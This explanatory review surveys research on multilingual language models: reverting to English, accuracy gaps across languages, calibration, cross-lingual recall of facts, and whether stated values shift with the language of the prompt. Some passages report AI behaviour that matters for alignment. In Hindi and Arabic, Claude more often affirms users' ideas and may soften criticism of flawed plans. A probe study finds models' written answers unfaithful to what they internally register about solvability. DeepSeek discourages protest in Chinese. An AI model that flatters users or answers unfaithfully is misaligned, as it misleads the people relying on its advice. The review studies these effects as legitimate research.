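| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0%, 0.5% | 0.2%, 0.1% |

Translation quality stayed the same or rose slightly. On programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 67.2% on the first attempt with the gate and 67.9% without it, but the gate lowered the share solved within ten attempts by 2.3 points.

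The gate can't tell apart languages that share a script. If a model put an English word into the Mombasa shopkeeper's Swahili answer, the gate would let it through, because both languages use Latin letters. The gate also always allows the script of the previous word, so a Korean reply that has already slipped into English can stay in English. Multilingual training is still the better remedy for whole replies in English, while the gate is more useful for the stray words that remain after training.

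### Leaving useful English alone

Any method of preventing slips into English must still allow English that belongs in the reply, such as a technical term in a Japanese answer or the examples in an English lesson for a Thai speaker.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gate would have blocked 13.3% of the English words that human annotators had judged natural in Qwen3-8B's translations. On sentences where Latin letters can be appropriate, the gate reduced the share of the model's translations containing Latin letters from 46.3% to 25.9%. That share was 38.4% for the reference translations but 23.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't obvious how much English is right. Choo and colleagues warn that treating all English as an error could make answers less accurate, because an English term is sometimes the most precise.

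The case for tolerating language switches is stronger in thinking traces, which exist mainly to reach an answer. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) analysed more than 80,000 of them. Correct answers were more common when switches preserved the meaning and the languages were more evenly mixed, while frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and a model may switch more often when it is already failing to solve a problem. But they give developers a reason to reduce erratic switching without forcing every trace into one language.

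## Are answers less accurate in other languages, and is an English default the cause?

Models usually answer less accurately in other languages than in English, but the gap varies widely. On a translated exam, one of the strongest current models does almost as well in Yoruba, a West African language with little training text, as in English, while a smaller model from the same company gets 13% fewer answers right. An English default probably explains only a small part of the gap. Training mostly on English text can produce both the default and the gap, so finding them together doesn't show that one causes the other.

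### Exam scores by language

Many developers test their models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, part of the company's documentation for software developers, gives the results for four Claude models as percentages of each model's English score.

| Language | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
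|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score can make the gap look smaller than it would seem to a user. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in English. If its Yoruba score is 87.0% of that, it gets 78.3% right, and its share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 21.7%. At 98.5% of the English score, the share of wrong answers would rise only to about 11%.

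Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here because Anthropic leaves out up to 1.7% of the questions from any one score, which is more than Fable's gap in Yoruba. These are questions that the models didn't answer or that Anthropic's safety filters blocked. The models reasoned at their highest effort setting, and the gap may be wider for quick replies.

An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* shows how quickly the gap has narrowed. Claude Opus 4 scored 78.9% of its English result in Yoruba and 89.5% in Swahili, while Haiku 3.5 scored 46.1% and 64.7%. Those scores come from a different translation of MMLU, so the comparison is rough, but that difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 46% to 87%. The small gap doesn't seem unique to Claude. Gemini 3.7 Flash came within three points of its English scores on mathematics and science in the low-resource Southeast Asian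 languages that Han and colleagues tested.

Developers often publish only an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that quality varies by language and reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across all 42 languages in Global-MMLU. A model could average 94.0% by scoring 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other.

Translated exams also test a narrow kind of knowledge. A question about American law is still about American law after it is translated into Swahili, so a high score doesn't show that a model could pass a Kenyan exam. INCLUDE, a benchmark in 44 languages, instead takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports INCLUDE results, but the September card for Fable 5.1 does not.

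### Advice and other open questions

Most people don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, modelled on real chatbot logs and free of cultural clues. They put each request to five open models ten times in each of six languages, and used a Cohere model to score the answers out of 5.

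All five models did best in English. Answers in Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese scored consistently higher than those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. Even Cohere's Aya models, which the company trained for multilingual use, gave worse answers in Swahili.

Jain and Chopra tested whether the judge was harsher on Hindi text by using software to translate some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even when the judge read them in Hindi. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers had worse content, at least by the judge's standards.

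But those standards may be biased towards English-speaking countries. In a separate test, the same judge could usually match an answer to the culture of its original language even after translation into English. The judge might therefore have preferred Western advice to equally good Indian advice. No human rated the answers, and the translation check didn't cover Swahili or Hebrew. The models were small or medium-sized, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

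*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German. Baluta, a former language examiner for the US government, gave Claude 12 prompts three times in each language and assessed all 216 answers alone. The answers averaged 266 words in French, 213 in English and 205 in German. Word counts are a poor guide to content, though, because German often uses one compound word where French uses several.

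The evaluation didn't measure accuracy, but one result is relevant. When a prompt left unclear what a word referred to, Claude declined to choose a reading in all three German runs, while in Spanish it chose one without comment. Baluta attributes this to German and Spanish conversational habits, but the sentence may instead have been less ambiguous in one of the languages, since they treat pronouns differently. A difference like this could matter to the shopkeeper in Mombasa, whose loan question has two answers depending on how the lender charges interest. For that question, a model that asks which method applies is more useful than one that picks a method without saying so.

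### Problems with no solution

Wrong answers do less harm if the model warns the user about them. If the shopkeeper forgets to say how long her loan lasts, there is no correct total, and the model should point this out.

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested this with ReliableMath, an existing English benchmark. They translated 313 of its solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants into French and Greek, then tested models in all three languages. The unsolvable variants lack or contradict essential information. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from the language model's internal state whether the problem has a solution. They used another language model to classify each written answer by whether it treated the problem as solvable. They call an answer faithful if this classification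 matches the probe's prediction.

| Model | Solvable problems solved (English, French, Greek) | Faithful answers (English, French, Greek) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3%, 55.6%, 56.5% | 61.2%, 61.5%, 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 54.3%, 53.7%, 49.8% | 71.2%, 73.0%, 72.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1%, 53.3%, 43.5% | 69.1%, 72.8%, 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3%, 15.0%, 14.4% | 54.4%, 52.9%, 49.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the probe separated solvable from unsolvable problems best in English, but their written answers were slightly less faithful in English than in other languages. Llama's answers, by contrast, were most faithful in English. So a model's answers don't necessarily reflect its uncertainty more faithfully in a language it handles better.

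The differences between languages are small (1.4 points for Gemma). The probe was also trained on the correct labels, so it shows what information the model's state contains, which is not quite the same as what the model "believes".

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the language. When the prompt allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable, Gemma's rate of faithful answers on unsolvable problems rose from 27.1% to 76.2% in English and from 28.7% to 78.7% in Greek. But with that prompt, Gemma and Qwen also rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English, so some of their apparent openness in those languages may be a greater readiness to reject any problem.

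### Asking a model whether it is right

Some applications ask a model to check its own answers and flag those with low confidence scores. The check can be in a different language from the question, for example when an English instruction asks about a Hindi answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer and the language of the checking instruction. The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages, and used the probability of the word "True" as the measure of a model's confidence in its answer.

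They sorted the answers into 15 groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between average confidence and share correct)

If a model's average confidence in a group of answers is 80% but only half of them are correct, the difference for that group is 0.30.

The average calibration error was between 0.27 and 0.37 on the three tests, so the models' confidence poorly matched their accuracy in every language. Changing only the language of the checking instruction moved the error by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest error on all three tests, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest, so English was not the best language for checking.

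Confidence in a single answer could change much more. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 with an English or French instruction and less than 0.001 with a Chinese or Hindi one. Yeom and colleagues kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, which may have contributed to such swings. A developer who sets a confidence threshold in English should still retest it before using it with instructions in another language.

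### Too little text

The most obvious cause of the gap is that models have less text to learn from in some languages. Claude's scores broadly fit this, since they are highest in languages such as Spanish and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. But the size of the gap also depends on the model. Fable 5.2 loses 1.5% of its English score in Yoruba, while Haiku 5.5 loses 13%. Anthropic may have trained Fable on much more Yoruba than Haiku, but more likely, stronger models learn more from a small amount of text and apply more of what they learned in other languages.

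Later training matters too. Jain and Chopra tested two models that different companies had built from Mistral Small. Sarvam-m, an Indian model, gave its better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral did so in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

Training a model on more text in a language can also narrow the gap without much improving its answers in that language. Krikri is a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Greek. On the solvable problems in Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' test, it scored 14.7% in Greek, compared with 14.4% for the original model, and 17.6% in English, compared with 23.3%. The gap between the two languages shrank from 8.9 percentage points to 2.9, almost entirely because the model got worse in English.

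### Facts that don't carry over

A model can also fail to use a fact in one language that it gives correctly in another. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model correctly answered Washington in English but answered Toronto in Italian.

Answering the question requires identifying the actress's country and then that country's capital. The researchers traced the first mistake to an attention head, a part of the model that passes information from one word's position to another's. This head drew on neurons associated with the United States for the English question, but on neurons associated with Canada for the Italian one. When the researchers strengthened the American neurons and suppressed the Canadian ones, the model answered the Italian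 question with "Washington".

Sun and colleagues conclude that in such failures the model has the facts but accesses them poorly. The experiment supports this explanation for Anna Faris, but the explanation is weaker for the gap as a whole. They chose their cases from questions the model had answered correctly in one language, so the model had to contain the fact. On their full test, Qwen answered only 23.0% of the questions correctly even in English, compared with 20.0% in Italian, 10.0% in Japanese and 8.8% in Hebrew.

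The proposed fix was to retrain only the attention heads ranked most important. Training 40 of these on 2,000 Japanese examples doubled accuracy in Japanese to 20.3% and raised the average over eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. But training 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking also raised the average, to 17.6%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on finding the right heads, which weakens the case that those heads were the cause.

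Models sometimes recall facts more easily in a language other than English. In one test, Yeom and colleagues asked models about the history, geography, society and celebrities associated with each of six languages. Accuracy averaged 60.8% when the question and the requested answer were both in the language associated with the topic, and 51.4% when both were in another language. For Hindi topics, using Hindi added 19 points after the researchers adjusted for the models' general weakness in Hindi. Without that adjustment, the benefit and the weakness roughly cancelled out.

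### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Flaws in the tests may explain part of the gap. Yeom and colleagues checked 24 questions per language from a professionally translated version of MMLU. They found major defects in 2 of the English questions, mostly doubtful answer keys, but in as many as 10 of the Chinese and Hindi ones. In some, the answer options no longer matched the original, and fractions had turned into dates.

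On this test, the ten models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. The researchers treat this gap as an upper limit on the effect of language, since a model can't reliably choose the right option if the translation has corrupted it. The sample of 24 is too small to estimate how much of the gap would disappear if the questions were translated correctly.

Claude's results limit how much this explanation can account for. If two-fifths of the Hindi questions in Global-MMLU were impossible to answer, Fable 5.2's Hindi score could not be 99.4% of its English score. Either the Hindi translations are better than that, or a strong model can often work out what a damaged question meant. Smaller models would be worse at this, so bad translations could explain more of their gap with English.

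Marking can distort the result in the opposite direction. When Yeom and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, the gap between English and Hindi questions fell from 19.8 points to 3.8, which made the models look almost as good in Hindi as in English. The judge accepted far too many answers. In a sample that people also marked, it accepted 66.0% of the multiple-choice answers, while the human reviewers accepted 37.9%.

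### Correct answers in the wrong language

Reversion creates a different problem, because an answer can be correct and still be of no use to someone who can't read it. For a single user:

usable answers = answers that are correct and in a language the user reads

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions from people in Mombasa who read only Swahili. The numbers here are invented.

| Replies | Model A | Model B |
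|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Swahili | 44 | 72 |
| Correct, in English | 36 | 2 |
| Wrong, in Swahili | 16 | 26 |
| Wrong, in English | 4 | 0 |
| **All correct replies** | **80** | **74** |
| **All replies in Swahili** | **60** | **98** |
| **Usable replies** | **44** | **72** |

Model B gives these users 72 usable answers and Model A only 44, but a benchmark that scores only correctness would rank Model A first, with a score of 80 to Model B's 74. Model A would be the better choice for someone who also reads English.

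Publishing separate scores for correctness and language fidelity helps, but the two scores don't show how many answers are usable. If 80 of 100 replies are correct and 60 are in Swahili, anywhere from 40 to 60 could be both. Multiplying the two rates gives 48, but the actual count for Model A is 44, because it is right more often in English (36 of 40) than in Swahili (44 of 60). Researchers therefore need to check each reply for both correctness and language.

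Yeom and colleagues found something similar on a trivia test. They had told their judge not to penalise replies in the wrong language, and the models did better when the question was in English. When they kept only replies in the requested language, the advantage shifted from English questions to English replies. Apparently, English questions had led the models to give some replies in English even when the prompt asked for another language, and those replies were more often correct. Reverting to English would have raised the score here while making the answers less useful.

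In that research, however, the models did not generally fall back on English. In the sample that people checked, only 61.4% of replies were in the requested language, and the models complied least often when asked for English, at 34.0%. When they failed to reply in English as requested, they presumably often kept to the language of the question.

Multiple-choice tests such as Global-MMLU are especially poor at revealing reversion to English. The letter B is the same in English and Swahili, so a model could explain every answer in English without losing marks. Strict marking can cause the opposite error, as when Marwah and colleagues' scoring counted correct answers as wrong because they were in Hindi script.

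### How much an English default could explain

An English default could make answers worse if the model replies in English to someone who can't read it, misunderstands a question while translating it into English, or applies American facts to a Kenyan problem. Leading models now rarely revert to English in widely used languages, so reversion can't explain much of their accuracy gap in those languages. Reversion remains a plausible cause in small models and in languages with very little text. Reasoning in English seems to narrow the gap more often than it widens it, at least for open models on hard mathematics.

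Qwen's mistake on the Anna Faris question also fits poorly with the idea that a model works entirely through English. If Qwen had translated the Italian question into English and answered it there, it should have said Washington, since the name is the same in both languages and the other words are easy to translate. The mistake makes more sense if the model shares some knowledge between languages but doesn't retrieve it equally well in each.

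English-heavy training text is a more likely cause of both the English default and the less accurate answers in other languages. It gives a model more practice in English and more facts in English, and makes it more likely to favour English words internally. Reducing that preference would not by itself supply the text missing in other languages. For example, post-training can make a model answer in Yoruba but leave it just as likely to be wrong.

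Researchers could separate the effect of an English default from the effect of scarce Swahili text by training several models on the same amount of Swahili but different amounts of English. They would then measure each model's preference for English and its accuracy in Swahili. If accuracy fell as the preference for English grew, the default itself would look harmful, but if accuracy rose, the extra English would be helping Swahili speakers despite the default. Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English in their small models' training data, but the other languages' shares shrank as it grew, so their design can't separate the effect of too much English from that of too little text in the other languages.

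## Do answers in other languages carry the values of English text?

Answers in other languages seem to carry the values of English text on some subjects. Chatbots express much the same liberal, secular views on gender equality and domestic violence in Arabic or Hindi as in English. But their tone varies with the language, and so can their opinions on geopolitics, work and family duty. Even where the answers match, English text may not be the reason, because developers also train models to express particular values.

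### Two predictions

Suppose the shopkeeper in Mombasa asks whether to repay her loan early or pay her nephew's school fees. If the model applies values from English text in every language, its answer should give family duty the same weight in Swahili as in English. Otherwise, it might give family more weight in Swahili. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) compares a model that answers alike in every language to a polyglot, and one whose answers depend on the language to a multitude of people who each speak one language and disagree.

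If a model consistently answers a question differently in different languages, that is evidence against an English default, at least on that question. Matching answers are weaker evidence for an English default, since a model could express the same values in every language for other reasons.

### Similar answers in six languages

Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. Some came straight from the survey, and others were requests for advice, such as what a parent should say to a son who has come out as gay. Piper paid translators to put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, for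 a total of 810 answers.

Most of the models' answers were strikingly similar across languages, though the models were more willing to answer some sensitive questions in certain languages than in others. In every language, they strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. They told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault, and pointed her to a helpline or support group. When they answered whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, they typically strongly agreed, compared with only 12% of people in the real survey.

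There were exceptions. When a user wanted to join a protest against new labour laws and had a worried sister, DeepSeek's English answers helped the user reassure her. Its Chinese answers did too, but they also reliably suggested alternatives to protesting, such as a lawful petition. ChatGPT showed no such reluctance in Chinese.

Open-ended questions also produced more varied answers. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in one Chinese answer and tolerance first in an English one. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, so Chinese culture may not explain the difference. Piper concluded that much of the apparent cultural difference is random variation.

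Three repeats are enough to reveal a large, consistent difference between languages, but they could easily miss a small one. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) finds that the method of sampling answers also significantly affects survey results, and recommends dozens of samples per question.

### Does thinking in English make the answers alike?

Piper sent most of the questions through the companies' developer interfaces, which returned answers without the models' reasoning. In a few trials in an ordinary chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English and then answered in the user's language. Piper suggested that if the other models did the same, it would explain why their answers were so uniform.

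This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o doesn't write a thinking trace before it answers, and its answers were uniform too. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested the idea in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They gave models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, in all four combinations. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. For each combination, they recorded how often a model judged that the writer had done wrong.

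The effect of the reasoning language is the average change in that rate when only the reasoning language changes:

reasoning effect = (|change on English dilemmas| + |change on Chinese dilemmas|) ÷ 2

Suppose a model blames the writer in 40% of English dilemmas and 38% of Chinese ones when it reasons in English, and in 32% of both when it reasons in Chinese. Switching the reasoning language from English to Chinese then lowers the rate by 8 points on English dilemmas and 6 points on Chinese ones, for an average effect of 7 points. Switching the dilemma's language from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 2 points when the model reasons in English and 0 when it reasons in Chinese, for an average effect of 1 point.

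Across nine models, the measured variation was 7.2 points from the reasoning language and 3.5 from the language of the dilemma. A model that always reasons in English would therefore lose the larger source of variation and keep only the smaller. This supports Piper's explanation for models that write reasoning traces, although the evidence covers only two languages. The instruction also told models to be "a native Chinese speaker", so some of the effect may come from playing that role.

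### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in Russian

Surveys and dilemmas are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most with Claude, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

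The researchers took 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's replies and merged similar ones into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation, without showing the conversations to the researchers. The researchers used a statistical method to find values that tend to appear together, which produced four axes, each running between two groups of values. For example, "encouragement" is near one end of an axis and "accuracy" is near the other. A conversation's position on an axis depends on which group's values appear more in it.

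People who write in Hindi may ask for different things from people who write in Russian, which could change Claude's answers without any effect of language. The researchers therefore adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed. These are the languages at the extremes of each axis after that adjustment:

| Axis | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
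|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Candour about uncertainty or polished execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |

Languages differed most on the first two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good it is.

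Claude's English answers are at or near one end of three axes, so Claude does not carry its English manner into every language. But the languages do not divide simply into English and the rest, since Russian is at the same end as English for rigour.

The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* specifies that this is the variation left after the adjustments. The figure measures how well a conversation's scores on the four axes summarise the values Claude expressed in it. It isn't the share of the variation due to language, which could be much smaller.

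The labels may also be biased. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the sample, assigned them, and it might label Hindi text as warm more readily than Russian text with the same content. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but according to The Decoder, the company doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

### Opinions on work and family

Answers in different languages differ in more than tone. Labat and colleagues tested models on 24 statements from the European Values Study in eight languages, including English, Czech, Norwegian and Russian. Survey organisations had already translated the statements for use with people, so machine translation couldn't distort them. The researchers presented each statement in 5,760 versions, with small changes of format and the answer options in every possible order, and recorded the option to which a model gave the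 highest probability.

Most of the 30 or so open models gave answers that varied with such details, so the researchers concentrated on the seven most consistent. The table covers the two largest of these and shows the number of languages in which each model's most common answer was to agree, stay neutral or disagree.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers should favour men over women | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 8 |
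| Same-sex couples are as good at parenting | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Children have a duty to care for ailing parents | 8, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 1 |
| People need a job to develop their talents | 7, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 1 |
| Work should come before leisure | 2, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1, 1, 6 | 1, 0, 7 |

To check that these splits were more than noise, the researchers calculated how much the language of a question reveals about the answer:

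information from language = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty once the language is known

If a model always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, knowing the language would provide one bit of information about its answer. The average over the seven models was 0.56 bits for the statement about jobs and talents and 0.12 bits for the one about favouring men. After adjusting for the number of possible values, knowing the language provided more information about the answers than knowing the order of the options did.

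These models therefore answer some questions the same way in every language and others differently. Llama gave the same answer about caring for parents in all eight languages, while Qwen's answers differed between languages, so consistency depends on the model as well as the question. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) also found that the effect of language depends on the model, using 86,400 dilemmas about Chinese social values in six languages.

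### Writing about China in Chinese

Political writing shows some of the largest differences. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) combined each of 60 issues from American and Chinese news with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. They framed each issue in three ways and used English and Chinese versions, for a total of 36,000 prompts. Four models answered every prompt, and a Gemini model rated the stance of each text. The table shows the share of texts about China-related issues that were wholly or mostly supportive, and the share that were wholly or mostly critical.

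| Model | Supportive: English, Chinese | Critical: English, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 11.2%, 31.3% | 33.4%, 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9%, 22.0% | 39.7%, 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1%, 38.0% | 34.1%, 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8%, 39.0% | 27.1%, 10.8% |

All four models wrote more favourably in Chinese, including the two American ones. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, GPT-4o Mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. This shift should not have happened if the models took their opinions from English text whatever the language of the request. Lim and Röttger suggest that Chinese training text may contain more domestic viewpoints and that the way each language frames an issue may also contribute, but they haven't separated the two effects.

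They also conclude that Chinese prompts make models more critical of the United States. Their totals support this for DeepSeek and Qwen, whose share of critical texts on US-related issues rose from about 19% to 30%. The share fell slightly for GPT-4o Mini and Llama. These totals are hard to interpret because the US-related group includes topics from Chinese news such as panda diplomacy, where a supportive text isn't praise for the United States.

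On average, changing the language altered the mix of stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did (0.066 versus 0.056, where zero means identical mixes). Language mattered more for many of the issues about China, and the model's origin mattered more for most of those about the United States.

Newer models' answers to some social questions also shift with language. In an informal test in March 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. In Arabic, the models generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower and religion higher. Their ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. The test covered only four languages and a short list of topics, so it is better evidence that such shifts still occur than of how common they are.

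### A shift towards whom?

Lower ratings for premarital sex in Arabic suggest that models move towards the opinions of a language's speakers, but this is not a general pattern. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. They compared each answer with the model's own English answer and with the answers of people who had taken the survey in that language:

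movement = distance from English answer to speakers − distance from new answer to speakers

Distances run from 0 to 1, and a positive result means changing the language brought the model closer to the speakers. In another condition, the researchers asked the model, still in the local language, to predict how someone from a particular country would answer.

| Model | Change from its English answers (language alone) | Movement towards speakers (language alone) | Movement when predicting |
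|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the answers but brought them hardly any closer to the speakers' opinions. For three of the four models, the answers moved slightly further away. A difference between languages therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model has picked up the local culture.

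GPT-5.4 and Gemini did much better when asked to predict the survey respondents' answers. GPT-5.4 closed about a fifth of the gap between its English answers and theirs, and did best on religion. The models evidently contain some information about what people elsewhere believe, but they give their usual answers unless the prompt asks for someone else's.

### How the findings fit together

The findings seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Agree-or-disagree questions show which side a model takes, while Anthropic's labels describe qualities such as encouragement and precision, which can differ even when two answers take the same side. For example, Claude could tell the shopkeeper in both Hindi and Russian that her loan is too expensive, but start with praise for her plan in Hindi and with the interest rate in Russian.

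The form of the question also matters. A scale from 0 to 100 or a long answer can reveal slight differences in emphasis that are lost when a model can only agree or disagree. This may be why Piper found the same supportive advice about a gay son in every language, while a numerical rating of homosexuality was lower in Arabic.

Neither point explains why Labat and colleagues found splits in forced choices, or why the stance itself changed in the texts about China. These differences seem to depend on the subject. Answers were most alike on sex discrimination and domestic violence, and varied more on work, family duty and government policies. Labat and colleagues suggest that answers vary less on subjects that developers cover when they train models to be harmless. Developers have strong reasons to stop a model from endorsing discrimination in any language, but little reason to train it on whether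 work should come before leisure.

### Why matching answers don't prove an English default

If harmlessness training makes a model's answers agree across languages, the values they share need not come from English text. A developer could train the model to express a chosen set of values and get the same answers in every language, even if the rest of the training text had no dominant language.

Political views learned from English text can easily carry over to other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested multilingual models on statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found few significant differences between languages. They then trained two of the models towards more left-wing or right-wing views, using only English material from party manifestos. The models' opinions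 shifted almost equally in all five languages.

A developer that trains its model's character mostly in English could therefore get similar results in Spanish without intending to. Although the training would be in English, the values would be those the developer chose, since the same method worked for both left-wing and right-wing views. The research does not show whether English has a special role, because the researchers trained only in English. Training in German might change opinions in English just as much. The result may also not extend to languages such as Hindi.

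Claude is the obvious case to examine because Anthropic trains it on a constitution, a published set of principles. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, choosing ones on which countries disagree. Its answers were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th in similarity. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages.

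Pourdavood argues that principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response push a model's answers to the end of a scale, beyond those of any population that inspired the principles. Such extreme answers would suggest that character training is responsible, because a model that only reproduced English text should answer within the range of English-speaking countries.

However, the comparison exaggerates how extreme Claude is, because it sets one respondent's answers against national averages, which are nearly always less extreme than many individuals' answers. For example, on whether drug addicts would be unwelcome neighbours, the two possible answers were scored 1 and 2. Claude scored 2 and the highest national average was 1.64, but that average means 64% of people in that country gave the same answer as Claude.

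The ranking of countries is also uncertain. Claude's correlation with Germany was 0.86 and with the United States 0.77, but the margins of error overlap. Besides, people who write a lot of English text online may be more liberal than the average American. Pourdavood acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the constitution's influence from that of the training text.

Asking a base model the same questions in several languages, and again after each stage of post-training, would help show why its answers match across languages. Answers that already matched in the base model would point to pretraining, and perhaps to English text, while character training would be the better explanation if they converged only later.

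### Should a model's values be the same in every language?

Piper welcomes the uniformity. Piper argues that a model is right to say a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, and that there is no reason to build a sexist model for people who would prefer one. Piper also argues that no model can be neutral, so adding local opinions to correct one bias would just introduce others, and likes the idea of everyone dealing with a single "shared reality" instead of living in separate bubbles.

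The objection is that the shared values belong to a particular culture, and most of the world's users had no part in choosing them. To test whether Claude adapts to a user's country, Pourdavood added "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries to requests for advice. In three-quarters of the comparisons, the position implied by the advice didn't change. Someone in Bangladesh who asks about family obligations gets essentially the same guidance as someone in Sweden, although the consequences of following it may differ greatly. Pourdavood also worries that people will write within the limits of such models, and that later models will learn from that writing, leaving less variety each time.

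Pourdavood doesn't want Claude to endorse harmful practices, and Piper doesn't claim that the values of the modern internet are neutral, so their positions are closer than they first appear. Much of their remaining disagreement is about circumstances more than values. Advice that supports a gay son, for example, should still take into account whether homosexuality is a crime where the family lives. Advice that ignores this is worse by liberal standards too. DeepSeek's caution about protests is harder to judge, because it could reflect real danger to a protester in China or a government's wish to discourage protest.

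A user's language is a poor guide to their circumstances or values. Spanish speakers live in many countries with different laws, and people within each country disagree. A model that adopted the majority view of Arabic speakers would fail those who hold a minority view, including some who turn to a chatbot because they can't raise the subject at home. Asking about the user's situation, or using what the user has already said about it, is safer than inferring values from the language.

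The case for uniformity is strongest for facts and the quality of criticism. A reader who asks about the same event in English and Chinese should get the same account. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation in Claude's manner is desirable, since some may reflect each language's conversational norms and some may mean that Claude serves certain speakers less well. More politeness in Hindi could be good manners, but if it means that Claude is less likely to mention a serious flaw in a business plan, Hindi speakers are getting worse advice.
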